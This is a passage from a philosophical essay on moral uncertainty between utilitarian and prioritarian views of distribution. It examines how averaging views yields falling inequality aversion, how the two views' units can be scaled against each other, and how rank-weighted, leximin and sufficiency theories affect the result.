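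In the running example, the floor is 0.5, half the weight of someone at level 100. A person at level 1,000,000 has a marginal weight of 0.01 on the square-root view, 0.1 with γ = 0.25, and 0.505 on the average of the utilitarian and square-root views. Someone uncertain between those two views would therefore rather give her two units of welfare than give one unit to someone at level 100.

The floor can also remove a limit on the losses that gains to the better off can outweigh. Without the floor, the moral value of raising one person's welfare has a finite upper bound if γ is above 1. For example, the view with γ = 2 can be written as −400/w. If Nagel's healthy child is at 20 and the disabled child at 10, raising the healthy child's welfare adds less than 20 to the total, however large the gain, because the child's contribution starts at −400/20 = −20 and never reaches zero. Letting the disabled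 child fall from 10 to 6⅔ lowers the total by 20, so on this view no benefit to the healthy child could justify that loss.

The parent who gives half her credence to utilitarianism disagrees, because for her a gain of 15 units to the healthy child is enough. Someone with only 1 per cent credence in utilitarianism would need a much larger gain, but a finite one would still be enough, because each further unit is worth at least 0.01. This effect of a small doubt will be unwelcome to anyone who thinks that some losses to the worst off should not be outweighed by gains to the better off, however large.

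The marginal weight has a floor only if utilitarianism itself has positive credence. If credence is spread evenly over γ from 0 to 2, utilitarianism (γ = 0) is a single point with zero credence. The combined degree still approaches 0 as the level rises, but the marginal weight falls to 0.11 at level 10,000 and 0.05 at 1,000,000. It continues towards zero, though more slowly than on any single Atkinson view with γ above zero.

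### The parallel with attitudes to risk

The formula for the degree of inequality aversion comes from the study of risk. If u(w) is the utility a person gets from wealth w, her absolute risk aversion is −u″(w)/u′(w), and her relative risk aversion is w times that. Absolute risk aversion describes her reluctance to take a bet of a fixed size, and relative risk aversion describes her reluctance to stake a fixed fraction of her wealth. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, related such a measure to the premium a person would pay to avoid a risk, and studied people whose risk aversion declines as they become richer.

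Pratt proved that if several utility functions each have decreasing absolute risk aversion, so does any sum of them with positive weights. A master's thesis by Jargalsaikhan (2010), *The measure of risk aversion*, sets out the proof for two functions. The risk aversion of the sum is the average of the two functions' risk aversions, weighted by marginal utility. Its rate of change is the same weighted average of their rates of change, which is zero or negative by assumption, minus the weighted variance of their risk aversions. This variance is the squared difference between the two risk aversions, multiplied by both functions' shares of total marginal utility. So the sum has strictly decreasing risk aversion even if each function's risk aversion is constant, as long as the two constants differ.

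Pratt's theorem is about absolute risk aversion, but the degree of inequality aversion corresponds to relative risk aversion. Conniffe proved that if each function has constant or decreasing relative risk aversion, so does their sum, and that a sum of power functions has strictly decreasing relative risk aversion unless all the exponents are equal. Atkinson views use power functions, so averaging Atkinson views with different exponents yields a view whose degree of inequality aversion falls as well-being rises.

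Another of Pratt's theorems shows in what sense the uncertain person's inequality aversion is intermediate. As Jargalsaikhan presents it, if one utility function is more risk averse than another at every level of wealth, it implies a higher premium for avoiding every risk, large or small. The theorem applies to distributions if we treat each person's welfare as one of N equally likely prizes. The moral counterpart of a gamble's cash value is the equally distributed equivalent, the welfare level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. The uncertain person's degree of inequality aversion is between the utilitarian's and the prioritarian's at every welfare level, so her equally distributed equivalent is also between theirs for every unequal distribution.

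If two people have welfare levels of 25 and 400, their mean welfare is 212.5. The equally distributed equivalent is 212.5 for the utilitarian, 156.25 for the square-root prioritarian and 188.2 for the uncertain person, who would therefore give up 11.5 per cent of total welfare to achieve equality. If the levels are instead 2,500 and 40,000, she would give up only 1.8 per cent. The prioritarian would give up 26.5 per cent in both cases. The uncertain person's inequality aversion always lies between that of the two views, but how close it is to each depends on the welfare levels.

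The results about falling degrees require views whose own degrees are constant or falling. Kolm-Pollak views, with marginal weights proportional to e^(−βw), have a rising degree. Mixing such a view with utilitarianism gives a linear function plus an exponential one. The decision theorist David Bell proposed this combination as a utility function for wealth, and Conniffe notes that its relative risk aversion can rise or fall depending on the range, and that it implies near risk neutrality at high wealth. With equal credences, β = 0.01 and a reference level of 100, the combined degree of inequality aversion starts near zero, peaks at 0.57 at about level 157, and falls to 0.09 by level 500, as utilitarianism's constant marginal weight comes to dominate.

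Uncertainty among Kolm-Pollak views can produce a constant γ. *Proper Risk Aversion* (Pratt and Zeckhauser 1987) treats power and logarithmic functions as mixtures of exponential ones. Similarly, suppose someone is sure that the right view belongs to the Kolm-Pollak family but unsure about β. Her credence in β has the density 100e^(−100β), with mean 0.01, and she scales every view to have slope 1 at level 100. The combined marginal weight at level w is the integral of 100e^(−100β)·e^(−β(w − 100)) over all positive β, which is 100/w. This is the marginal weight of the Atkinson view with γ = 1, so she ranks outcomes exactly as someone certain of that view would, although she has no credence in any Atkinson view.

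## Who decides how the two views' units compare?

The running example used 20√w for the prioritarian view, which puts the reference level at 100. A committed prioritarian could also use 10√w or 40√w, since her ranking of outcomes would be the same. But when the two views are averaged, the multiplier sets how much the prioritarian view counts against the utilitarian one, and neither view determines what it should be. If averaging hides a value choice, it is most likely the choice of multiplier.

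### Credence and scale merge into one number

Let g be some standard version of the priority function, such as √w, and let k be the number of utilitarian units that one unit of g is worth. This k is the scale between the views. A person with credence p in utilitarianism then has the combined function

h(w) = p·w + (1 − p)·k·g(w)

As long as p is above zero, we can divide by it without changing any ranking:

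h(w)/p = w + λ·g(w), where λ = (1 − p)k/p

Her ranking depends on p and k only through λ, which is the scale k multiplied by the odds she gives prioritarianism. If she has credence 1/2 in 40√w, the odds are 1 and λ is 40. If she has credence 2/3 in 20√w, the odds are 2 and λ is also 40. Two people with these credences and scales would make the same choice in every case, although one thinks the two views are equally likely and the other thinks prioritarianism is twice as likely as utilitarianism.

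New arguments need not make their choices differ either. Suppose both hear an argument that cuts their odds on prioritarianism to a quarter of what they were. Their credences in it fall to 1/5 and 1/3, but λ falls to 10 for both, so they still agree about every choice.

The choice of scale can also produce either verdict whenever the views disagree. Suppose outcome A is ahead of B by U units on the utilitarian view, and B is ahead of A by V units of g on the prioritarian view. The person prefers A if U is greater than λV and B if it is smaller. Unless she is certain of one view, a small enough k makes her prefer A and a large enough k makes her prefer B. Someone with only 1 per cent credence in prioritarianism will rank outcomes exactly like the person in the running example if she writes the prioritarian view as 1,980√w. Without some limit on k, averaging settles only the cases in which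 the two views don't conflict.

Each further view needs its own scale, so Tracy, who has credence in utilitarianism and 98 prioritarian views, has 98 scales to choose. Ruling out utilitarianism would still leave her with 97. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes someone who is certain that prioritarianism is right for distributing scarce healthcare but unsure how to weight people at different levels of welfare. She has no doubt about what kind of value is at stake, but the rival weightings don't determine how to calibrate one against another, a difficulty Makins calls the Scale Problem.

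### Moving the reference level

It is easier to have opinions about the reference level than about k, but the two carry the same information. The function k√w has slope k/(2√w), which equals 1 at a welfare level of k²/4. With credence 1/2 in each view, three choices of reference level give these results:

| Reference level | Prioritarian function | Combined weight at 25 | Combined weight at 100 | Weight at 25 relative to 100 |
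|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 10√w | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 20√w | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 40√w | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |

Suppose she can give either 1 unit of welfare to the person at 25 or 1.4 units to the person at 100. She helps the better-off person if her reference level is 25 and the worse-off person if it is 100 or 400, with the switch at about 44. Raising the level from 100 to 400 has the same effect as raising her credence in prioritarianism from 1/2 to 2/3, and lowering it from 100 to 25 has the same effect as lowering her credence from 1/2 to 1/3.

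The first two rows of the table can come from one belief described in two ways. She thinks a benefit to the person at 25 is equally likely to matter as much as the same benefit to the person at 100 or twice as much. If she takes the benefit at 100 as her unit, the benefit at 25 is worth 1 or 2, which averages 1.5. If she takes the benefit at 25 as her unit, the benefit at 100 is worth 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75, so the benefit at 25 is worth 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as much. Both calculations are correct, but each holds a different benefit constant across the views, which amounts to choosing a different reference level.

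The choice of reference level matters more when the prioritarian view is more averse. For an Atkinson view, doubling the reference level multiplies λ by 2^γ, which is 1.4 for the square-root view and 4 for the view with γ = 2. Nagel's parent, with equal credences and a reference level of 20, clearly preferred the suburb. If she raises her reference level to 60, the city's lead on the prioritarian view grows from 0.44 to 4, which equals the suburb's lead on the utilitarian view, so she is indifferent. Above 60, she prefers the city. With a 1 per cent credence in the view with γ = 3, that view dominates below about level 22 if the reference level is 100, and below about 216 if it is 1,000.

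### Does priority add weight or take it away?

We could compare the two views' units if the views agreed on how much a benefit to some person matters. MacAskill and colleagues, who use utilitarianism and prioritarianism as their example of theories that may have no common scale, ask whether prioritarianism is utilitarianism with more concern for the worse off or utilitarianism with less concern for the better off. On the first reading, the views agree about people at the top, and on the second, they agree about people at the bottom. The prioritarian ranking is the same on both readings, so it can't settle which one is right.

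They also test a more ingenious proposal. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one such life might serve as a common unit. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and the priority function is the square root of years lived. If both are 16, saving one is worth 9 on the utilitarian view and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian view, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If both are 64, saving one is still worth 9 on the utilitarian view but only about 0.54 on the prioritarian view, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. (MacAskill and colleagues round this to 18.) The proposal is therefore inconsistent, because it gives different exchange rates between the same two units.

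Choosing which lives to match is the same as choosing a reference level, the point where the two views agree. Matching the younger pair sets it at about 20 years, and matching the older pair sets it at about 68. Each figure lies within the nine years that the drug would add.

Setting the two views' units equal at the population's average welfare would undo the theorem, though the average may seem a neutral choice. Suppose the average is 100, so that a benefit to someone at 25 counts 1.5 times as much as the same benefit to someone at 100. If other people then become much better off and the average rises to 400, the benefit at 25 counts 1.67 times as much, although neither of the two people has gained or lost anything. A decision-maker choosing between 1 unit for the person at 25 and 1.6 units for the person at 100 would switch from helping the better-off person to helping the worse-off one.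 This violates separability, because the switch results from a change in the lives of people the choice doesn't affect. To keep a single prioritarian rule, she has to set the units equal at a fixed welfare level that doesn't change with the population.

### Scales that come from the options

Another approach is to look for a fair way to combine the views without trying to find out how their units compare. MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting for theories that measure differences in value but share no scale. We rescale each view's scores so that every view has the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean score), and then average them by credence as before.

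Proponents of equalizing variance want to give each view "equal say". A view that scores all options alike has no influence on the choice, so they measure any other view's influence by how far its scores are from the nearest set of equal scores. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so views with equal standard deviations have equal influence. They also measure a view's influence by how much a tiny increase in credence in it would improve the resulting choices by that view's own standard, and this too singles out variance. They prefer this method to the philosopher Ted Lockhart's earlier proposal to equalize the gap between the best and worst options, which they argue gives too much power to theories that sort almost everything into two classes, such as an absolute ban on lying.

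Here is how variance voting works for two people and four possible outcomes.

| Option | Welfare levels | Sum of w | Sum of √w |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | 16 and 144 | 160 | 16 |
| B | 64 and 81 | 145 | 17 |
| C | 49 and 49 | 98 | 14 |
| D | 1 and 121 | 122 | 12 |

A is best on the utilitarian view and B is best on the square-root view. C and D are worse than A and B on both views, so nobody who takes only these views seriously would choose C or D.

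Suppose first that the menu is A, B and C. The standard deviation is 26.4 for the utilitarian scores and 1.25 for the prioritarian scores. Measured in standard deviations, A leads by 15/26.4, or 0.57, on the utilitarian view, and B leads by 1/1.25, or 0.80, on the prioritarian view. If she gives the two views equal credence, she should choose B.

If D replaces C, the standard deviations become 15.6 and 2.16. A then leads by 0.96 on the utilitarian view and B by only 0.46 on the prioritarian view, so she should choose A. Her choice between A and B has reversed, even though she would never take C or D. C is terrible on the utilitarian view, so including it widens the spread of the utilitarian scores and shrinks A's normalized lead. D does the same to the prioritarian scores and B's lead. The implied reference level is about 112 with C on the menu and 13 with D.

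No fixed ranking of outcomes fits both choices, because it would have to put B above A and A above B.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept this kind of instability. They reply that variance voting does not describe how the theories really compare, so it cannot get the comparison wrong from one decision to the next. They are defending it as a way of coping with incomparable theories, but anyone who uses it this way has given up the claim that moral uncertainty makes her a prioritarian with one particular function.

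The alternative is to compute the variance over all conceivable options, which would give the same scale in every decision. MacAskill and colleagues think this version would be hard to use, because nobody can survey all conceivable options. It also needs a measure, which specifies how much of the space of possibilities each option takes up. They introduce measures to address a different problem: describing one option as two (flicking a switch to the left or to the right, say) changes the variance.

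In the running example, the choice of measure determines how the units compare. Suppose the measure spreads each person's welfare evenly and independently between 0 and some maximum M. The variance is then M²/12 per person for w and M/18 per person for √w. Equalizing the variances makes k the square root of 1.5M, which puts the reference level at 0.375M. If the best conceivable life is at level 100, the reference level is 37.5, and she gives 1.4 units to the person at 100 rather than 1 unit to the person at 25. If it is at level 1,000, the reference level is 375 and she gives the 1 unit to the person at 25 instead, so her choice between these two people depends on how good a life she imagines someone else could have.

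Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes a different normalization, which scales each view's scores to add up to the same total across the available options. Some elections similarly give each voter a fixed number of votes to spread over the candidates. He argues that this normalization gives the views equal say, while a view on which the options differ greatly can still have more effect on the outcome.

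Among A, B and C, with a total of 100 for each view, A leads by 3.7 on the utilitarian view and B leads by 2.1 on the prioritarian view. The uncertain person therefore chooses A, but under variance voting, which is also meant to treat the two views fairly, she chose B.

Fixed-sum scaling also requires scores of zero or more, and its results depend on where zero is set. The prioritarian scores for Nagel's parent were −60 for the city and −60.44 for the suburb, so she has to add a constant first. If she adds 61, the scores become 1 and 0.56, and the city leads by 28.6 points out of 100. This is more than the suburb's lead of 6.25 on the utilitarian view, so the city wins. If she adds 1,000, the city leads by only 0.02 and the suburb wins. Under ordinary averaging, neither constant would change the ranking.

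Leicht leaves the constant open for theories with no natural zero, and regards it as a way to express how much is at stake. But this parent was trying to find out how much is at stake on one view relative to the other. A related rule, which the economist Amartya Sen discussed, fixes the constant by setting the worst available option to zero. It then has the same problem as variance voting, because B wins when C is available and A wins when D is.

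### Comparisons from the content of the theories

Formulas applied to scores leave out the reasons people have for holding a view. Tarsney (2017) argues in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that we should compare and combine theories based on their content, including the deeper claims that explain or justify the values they assign.

Comparing units works best when the theories share a component. Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, summarizes a version of Tarsney's idea with two theories that agree about the value of pleasure, but only one of them also values beauty. We can scale the theories so that pleasure has the same value on both, and then see how much beauty adds. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism share no such component, because both value only welfare and they disagree about how its value changes from one level to another.

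A person's reasons for prioritarianism might still help settle how the units compare. If she thinks that everyone's welfare matters as much as utilitarians believe, and that the badly off have a further claim, her priority function should never give anyone a marginal weight below 1. If she instead thinks that benefits count fully when they go to people who have nothing, and count less as people's lives improve, it should never give anyone a marginal weight above 1.

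An Atkinson function with γ above zero cannot fit either idea at every level, whatever its scale, because its slope falls from infinity near the bottom towards zero at the top. A function such as w + 20√w would fit the first idea, and a Kolm-Pollak function with slope 1 at level zero would fit the second. So if she takes content seriously, she may find that she has been averaging the wrong functions. But many people who give prioritarianism some credence have no such specific rationale. In stating the view, Parfit compares recipients with one another but does not say how any of them compares with the same person on a utilitarian view.

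Carr thinks that all the proposals for comparing theories face objections, some of them serious, and favours an approach that does without theories. We assign credences directly to hypotheses about how choiceworthy an option is, and then take the expected value. The uncertain person would need to say how much a benefit at 25 and a benefit at 100 are each worth on each hypothesis, in units that stay the same across hypotheses. Dividing her credence evenly between the benefit at 25 being worth the same as the benefit at 100 and its being worth twice as much is not enough, since we have seen that this is compatible with both 1.33 and 1.5. The reference level then becomes part of what she believes about morality rather than a technical setting, but she still needs some reason to believe one level over another.

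### Are such comparisons meaningful at all?

Nissan-Rozen (2015) thinks the search for a scale is misguided. In *Against Moral Hedging*, he presents a counterexample to maximizing expected moral value and to a larger family of rules for moral uncertainty. He suggests that these rules fail because they falsely assume that moral value can be meaningfully compared between theories.

His argument concerns people who face factual uncertainty and, at the same time, moral uncertainty about how risk-averse morality requires us to be. It relies on a principle he calls Standard Dominance. This kind of moral uncertainty is awkward for anyone who needs a scale for comparing the views, because two views can agree about every certain outcome and still leave the scale unsettled. Suppose only one person's welfare is at stake, and we are unsure whether to maximize its expected value or the expected value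 of its square root. Both views prefer more welfare to less, so they rank all certain outcomes the same way. Now compare a certain level of 54 with an even chance of 16 or 100. The gamble is better by 4 on the risk-neutral view, and the certain level is better by 0.35 on the square-root view. With equal credence in each view, we should take the gamble if we set the scale so that the views agree about small benefits at level 25, and refuse it if we set the scale so that they agree at level 100.

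MacAskill and colleagues answer the counterexample in a footnote. They argue that someone who is truly unsure how risk-averse she morally ought to be should not find Standard Dominance plausible, and the argument fails without that principle. If they are right, Nissan-Rozen has not refuted averaging, but his explanation of what goes wrong could still be correct. Their reply also doesn't provide a scale for comparing the two views' units.

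Another response is that the sceptic denies too much. In the example of pleasure and beauty, it seems possible to say that one theory finds more value in a painting than the other, because they agree about everything else. One meaningful comparison would refute the claim that all such comparisons are meaningless. But it would not show that utilitarianism and prioritarianism are comparable, and the sceptic's case is much stronger for this pair.

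Makins tries to avoid comparing theories. He asks how much the agent would desire an option, supposing a given theory is true, and averages those desires. Nagel's parent would imagine that utilitarianism is true and ask how strongly she would then want the suburb. She would do the same for prioritarianism and the city, and compare the two desires. Both desires are hers, so their strengths are amounts of the same psychological quantity.

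The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that we cannot compare desires across suppositions, because a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things and not part of what we evaluate. Makins replies that we easily compare beliefs across suppositions. For example, we can ask whether rain in London is more likely given rain in Leeds than tuberculosis is given a positive test.

If Makins is right, the parent decides how the units compare, and λ depends on the strength of her desires as well as on her credences. Two parents with the same credences could then have different combined functions without either making a mistake. The theorem may also not apply to the parent's averaged desires, because Makins allows people's suppositional desires to reflect self-interest and other commitments as well as morality. If she would care more about one child than the other even while supposing that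 prioritarianism is true, her averaged desires will not treat the children alike and will not follow any prioritarian rule.

Even if Nissan-Rozen is right, a Pigou-Dalton transfer raises the average at every positive value of k, so nobody needs a scale to endorse it. But the verdict can depend on k when helping the worse off reduces total welfare, as it does in most of the choices that divide utilitarians from prioritarians. For those choices, someone who rejects every scale will have to use a rule that doesn't need one.

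### Spreading credence over scales

Averaging over several possible scales gives the same result as using a single scale. Suppose the person in the running example thinks the reference level is equally likely to be 25, 100 or 400, so that k is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 40. Her combined function is linear in k, so it depends only on the mean of k. That mean is 23.3, which corresponds to a single reference level of 136, and a benefit at 25 then counts 1.54 times as much as one at 100.

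This calculation measures the prioritarian view in utilitarian units. She could just as well measure the utilitarian view in prioritarian units, in which case one unit of w is worth 1/10, 1/20 or 1/40 of a unit of √w. The mean of these is 0.058, which corresponds to a k of 17.1 and a reference level of about 73. A benefit to the person at 25 then counts only 1.46 times as much as the same benefit to the person at 100. If she has to choose between giving 1 unit to the person at 25 and 1.5 units to the person at 100, she would help the worse-off person by her first calculation but the better-off person by her second.

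The more uncertain she is about the scale, the further apart the two methods' results are, and the more her choices depend on which view's units she holds fixed. If the three possible reference levels are 1, 100 and 10,000, the first method gives a single level of about 1,370 and the second gives one of about 7. She could avoid the conflict by taking the geometric mean of k, which gives 20 and a reference level of 100 in both examples, whichever view's units she holds fixed. But this is a new rule for combining hypotheses, and the argument for MEC from ordinary uncertainty doesn't support it.

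To average over scales without this arbitrariness, she needs units that belong to neither view. According to Carr, William MacAskill has defended something like this by comparing choiceworthiness with electric charge. An object's charge does not depend on the units we choose to measure it in, and likewise there would be a fact about how choiceworthy an option is on each theory. If so, "prioritarianism" covers many theories that rank outcomes identically but differ in how much is at stake, as does "utilitarianism", and she would need credences over all of them. Averaging would then give a definite λ, equal to the credence-weighted amount of value per unit of √w divided by the credence-weighted amount per unit of w. But theories that differ only in how much is at stake agree about every choice between outcomes, so it is hard to see what could count as evidence for one over another.

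She could instead treat the scale as indeterminate within limits. Carr develops imprecise choiceworthiness mainly for theories that rank options without measuring the gaps between them, but the idea also suits an imprecise scale. If every reference level from 25 to 400 is acceptable, a benefit at 25 counts between 1.33 and 1.67 times as much as one at 100. She should then give 1 unit to the person at 25 rather than 1.3 units to the person at 100, but she should favor the person at 100 if they would get 1.7 units. If they would get between 1.33 and 1.67 units, her view doesn't settle whom to benefit. She also has to choose the limits of 25 and 400. If she drops them, the range widens to everything between 1 and 2, and her view settles only the cases where the two views don't conflict.

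She might set the scale from her judgement about a single case. If she thinks that 1 unit for someone at 25 is worth 1.5 units for someone at 100, then λ must be 20. Her other trade-offs follow from that number. For example, a benefit at 100 must count 1.33 times as much as one at 400. This procedure is workable and keeps her judgements consistent with one another. But her judgement about the first case already determines how much priority the worse-off person should have, so her credences have no effect. She would get the same λ whether her credence in prioritarianism were 10 per cent or 90 per cent, because k would adjust to compensate.

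## Which other theories of distribution break the result?

Even once the scale is settled, the theorem applies only if every view with positive credence adds up a linear or concave function of each person's welfare. Several well-known theories of distribution do not. Some weight people by their position relative to others, some give absolute priority to the badly off, and some hold that priority ends once people have enough. Suppose a person who is unsure about utilitarianism and prioritarianism adds one of these theories to her credences, and all outcomes are certain. Does her averaged ranking still satisfy Pigou-Dalton, separability and continuity?

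### Weighting people by rank

A rank-weighted view, also called a generalized Gini view, ranks people from worst off to best off and multiplies each person's welfare by a weight that depends only on their rank. The worst-off person has the largest weight, and each person further up the ranking has a smaller one. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends such a view by asking how people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

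Buchak's formula uses an importance function, which gives the weight of a benefit that only the top fraction p of the population enjoys. For a utilitarian this weight is simply p. If it is p², benefits that reach only the better off count for less than the share of people who receive them. Buchak's Policy X puts 20 per cent of people at level 1, 50 per cent at level 4, 29 per cent at level 6 and 1 per cent at level 7. Policy Y puts everyone at 4. Average welfare under X is 4.01, so a utilitarian narrowly prefers X. With p², the first unit counts in full because everyone has it. The next three units reach only the top 80 per cent and count 0.64 each, the two after that reach only the top 30 per cent and count 0.09 each, and the last counts almost nothing. X then scores 3.10 and Y scores 4, so Y ranks higher.

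Averaging this view with utilitarianism produces another rank-weighted view. With equal credence, the importance function is 0.5p + 0.5p², and X scores 3.56. She would prefer X only if her credence in utilitarianism were above 98.9 per cent. Setting the scale is also easier here than for prioritarianism, because both views can treat one more unit for everyone as an improvement of one, whatever level people start from, so there is no reference level to choose.

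Averaging a rank-weighted view with a prioritarian one produces a rule that belongs to neither family. In a three-person example, the rank weights are 1.5 for the worst off, 1 for the middle person and 0.5 for the best off. The prioritarian view assigns a value of 20√w to a person's welfare w, and each view has credence 1/2. A policy would raise Ann's welfare from 25 to 36, lower Ben's from 100 to 81 and leave Cal's unchanged. The table shows how much the policy changes each score.

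| Situation | Rank-weighted score | Prioritarian score | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cal is at 400 | −2.5 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Cal is at 49 | +7 | 0 | +3.5 |
| Cal is at 380, and Ann and Ben also start 20 lower | −2.5 | +12.6 | +5.05 |

When Cal is at 400, Ben is in the middle and his loss of 19 counts in full. When Cal is at 49, Ben is the best off and his loss counts half. The uncertain person therefore opposes the policy in the first row and supports it in the second, although the policy doesn't affect Cal. This violates separability, so no prioritarian function fits her choices. No set of rank weights fits them either, because her verdict reverses when everyone is lowered by 20 in both outcomes, a change that leaves the ranks and differences the same and so cannot alter a rank-weighted verdict.

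Any positive credence in these rank weights makes the average violate separability, because the weight of Ben's welfare relative to Ann's then depends on whether Cal is above them both or between them. The average still satisfies Pigou-Dalton and continuity, since both views do. Any welfarist ranking that meets these two conditions can be written as total welfare minus a measure of inequality, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Decomposition Theorem.

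Some egalitarians would welcome the loss of separability. The encyclopedia describes a case from the philosopher Larry Temkin, in which space travellers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. Temkin thinks the travellers should accept a larger sacrifice if the inhabitants are worse off, rather than better off, than everyone else in the universe, even if their absolute level and their benefit are the same in both cases. Someone who gives egalitarianism some credence for this kind of reason should expect her average to depend on people whom she cannot affect.

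### Absolute priority

Leximin compares two outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person in each. If those levels are equal, it compares the second worst off, and so on. Lexical sufficientarianism sets a threshold T, the level at which a person has enough. It first compares outcomes by people's welfare up to T, with priority to those further below it, and uses welfare above T only to break ties.

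No numerical score can represent either leximin or lexical sufficientarianism. Both fail continuity, but that alone doesn't rule out a score, because some discontinuous rankings have one. For leximin, suppose there are two people, and for each level x compare the outcomes (x, x + 1) and (x, x + 2). The second is better, so any score must leave a gap between them. If we raise x even slightly, both new outcomes beat both old ones, so the new gap lies entirely above the old one. Every real number x therefore needs its own gap. Each gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains, so we would need a different fraction for every real number. This is impossible because the real numbers, unlike the fractions, cannot be listed one after another. The same proof works for lexical sufficientarianism if we use (x, T + 1) and (x, T + 2), with x below T.

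The expected choiceworthiness rule averages numbers, so it cannot include either view unchanged. An obvious fix is to treat a loss with absolute priority as infinitely bad. MacAskill and colleagues examine this fix for a different kind of absolutism. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He is 99 per cent confident in utilitarianism and has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying. If lying is infinitely bad on the second view, Doug must not lie, however small his credence in that view. If he also has some credence in an absolute duty to save the ten people, both options score minus infinity and the rule cannot rank them.

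MacAskill and colleagues reply mainly that infinite stakes cause the same problem under factual uncertainty, where nobody has a fully satisfactory solution. They also suggest two ways to represent absolutist views without infinities. One is to treat such a view as only ranking the options, and to combine it with other views by a voting rule instead of an average. The other is to score each option with a pair of numbers, where the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal.

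The method of pairs can be adapted to a sufficiency threshold. Suppose T is 50, and a policy would lower one person from 40 to 39 while raising another from 60 to 90. On the lexical view, the loss goes in the first number and the gain in the second. For someone uncertain between this view and utilitarianism, the verdict depends on where the utilitarian's net gain of 29 goes. If it goes in the second number, any credence in the lexical view is enough to block the policy. If it goes in the first, and the loss at 40 counts as one unit on both views, she supports the policy if her credence in the lexical view is below 29/30.

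MacAskill and colleagues find the equivalent of the first option more natural for Doug, but they are not certain, so they would have him split his credence between the two versions of utilitarianism. The version that contributes to the first number then determines what he should do, unless his credence in it is very small. Doug should lie as long as his credence in that version is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in the absolute ban. In the sufficiency case, the averaged first number is a sum over people of a function that is concave below T and straight above it, and welfare above T still adds to the sum. The average therefore loses the absolute priority that defined the lexical view, except when there are ties.

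Leximin needs a longer list of numbers, one for each person from the worst off upwards. If we add utilitarian total welfare to the first entry, the average for that entry combines total welfare with the welfare of the worst-off person. This score is rank-weighted, so it violates separability, although utilitarianism and leximin both satisfy it. Suppose a policy raises Ann from 25 to 36 and lowers Ben from 100 to 85, and a unit of total welfare counts as much as a unit for the worst-off person. With equal credence in the two theories, the policy adds 3.5 to the first entry if Cal is at 400, because Ann is then the worst off, but subtracts 2 if Cal is at 10.

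If welfare came only in whole numbers, leximin would have a score. For ten people, the Kolm-Pollak function −10^(−w) ranks outcomes exactly as leximin does, because one unit for someone then outweighs any benefits to nine people who are already better off. The theorem would then apply, so averaging leximin with utilitarianism would yield a prioritarian rule. With a reference level of 20, the leximin part gives a marginal weight of 0.1 at level 21 and 1,000 at level 17, so the average is close to utilitarian a little above 20 and close to leximin a little below it. But −100^(−w) gives the same leximin ranking and a different average. A believer in leximin has no reason to prefer either function, since she thinks the sizes of differences in score are meaningless.

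### Enough, without absolute priority

A milder sufficiency view counts each person's welfare up to the threshold and ignores the rest, so it adds up min(w, T), the smaller of w and T. With credence p in utilitarianism and 1 − p in this view, the combined function is

h(w) = p·w + (1 − p)·min(w, T)

A small benefit has weight 1 below the threshold and weight p above it. If the threshold is 50 and p is 1/2, benefits at level 40 count twice as much as benefits at 60 and the same as benefits at 30. The average is separable and continuous, but it satisfies Pigou-Dalton only in part. A transfer from someone above the threshold to someone below it is an improvement, but a transfer between two people on the same side makes no difference.

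In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one outcome has half the population living for 300 years and the other half for 100, while the other outcome has everyone living for 200. Welfare is proportional to length of life, and 100 years is enough to reach the sufficientarian threshold. Utilitarians are indifferent between the outcomes, as are sufficientarians who don't object to inequality above the threshold, so someone who divides her credence between these two views is indifferent too. If she moves even a little credence to a prioritarian view, she will prefer the equal outcome, and her combined function becomes strictly concave everywhere.

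She may also become a prioritarian just by being unsure how much is enough. Suppose she is certain of the min(w, T) view but spreads her credence over T with a density of 0.02e^(−0.02T), so that the mean threshold is 50. A benefit at level w matters only if T is above w, which she believes with credence e^(−0.02w). This is also the marginal weight at w on the Kolm-Pollak view with β = 0.02. She therefore ranks outcomes exactly as that view does, although none of the views she considers possible gives more weight to someone at 10 than to someone at 20 when both are below the threshold.

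With a single known threshold, the average resembles the philosopher Liam Shields's position. Shields thinks that our reasons to benefit people change once they have enough, but that further benefits and inequalities still matter. *Why not More Equality?* points out that his principle is only a partial theory of justice, because it needs a second principle for people above the threshold. For the uncertain person, utilitarianism is that second principle, and her credence in it determines how much weight benefits above the threshold get.

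Bukoski's argument in *Moral Uncertainty and Distributive Sufficiency* also reaches a threshold, but for a different reason: libertarians object to how welfare is redistributed. A simple model (not his own) shows how a threshold can emerge from views that have none. The model gives equal credence to utilitarianism, the prioritarian view 20√w and a libertarian view on which taxing away one unit of welfare is as bad as losing one unit at level 100. If one unit is taxed from someone at level 10,000 and given to someone at level w, the recipient's gain is worth 1 + 10/√w on the first two views together, and the donor's loss 1.1. The transfer is worth making only if the difference exceeds the libertarian objection, which counts for 1, so w must be below about 83. If libertarianism instead has credence 1/2 and the other two views 1/4 each, the threshold falls to about 23.

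Bukoski sees room for compromise among people whose credences favour different thresholds. He compares his principle to Shields's, because benefits to people above the threshold remain desirable even though they no longer justify coercion. In the model, a voluntary gift to someone at 90 still raises the score, so the same final distribution scores differently depending on whether gifts or taxes produced it. The average is therefore not even welfarist, because no function of people's welfare could reproduce it.

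### Extra weight for the better off

Suppose now that the view she adds is convex. Take credence 1/2 in 20√w and 1/2 in w²/200, which both have slope 1 at level 100. The combined function is h(w) = 10√w + w²/400, and its second derivative is

h″(w) = −2.5·w^(−3/2) + 1/200

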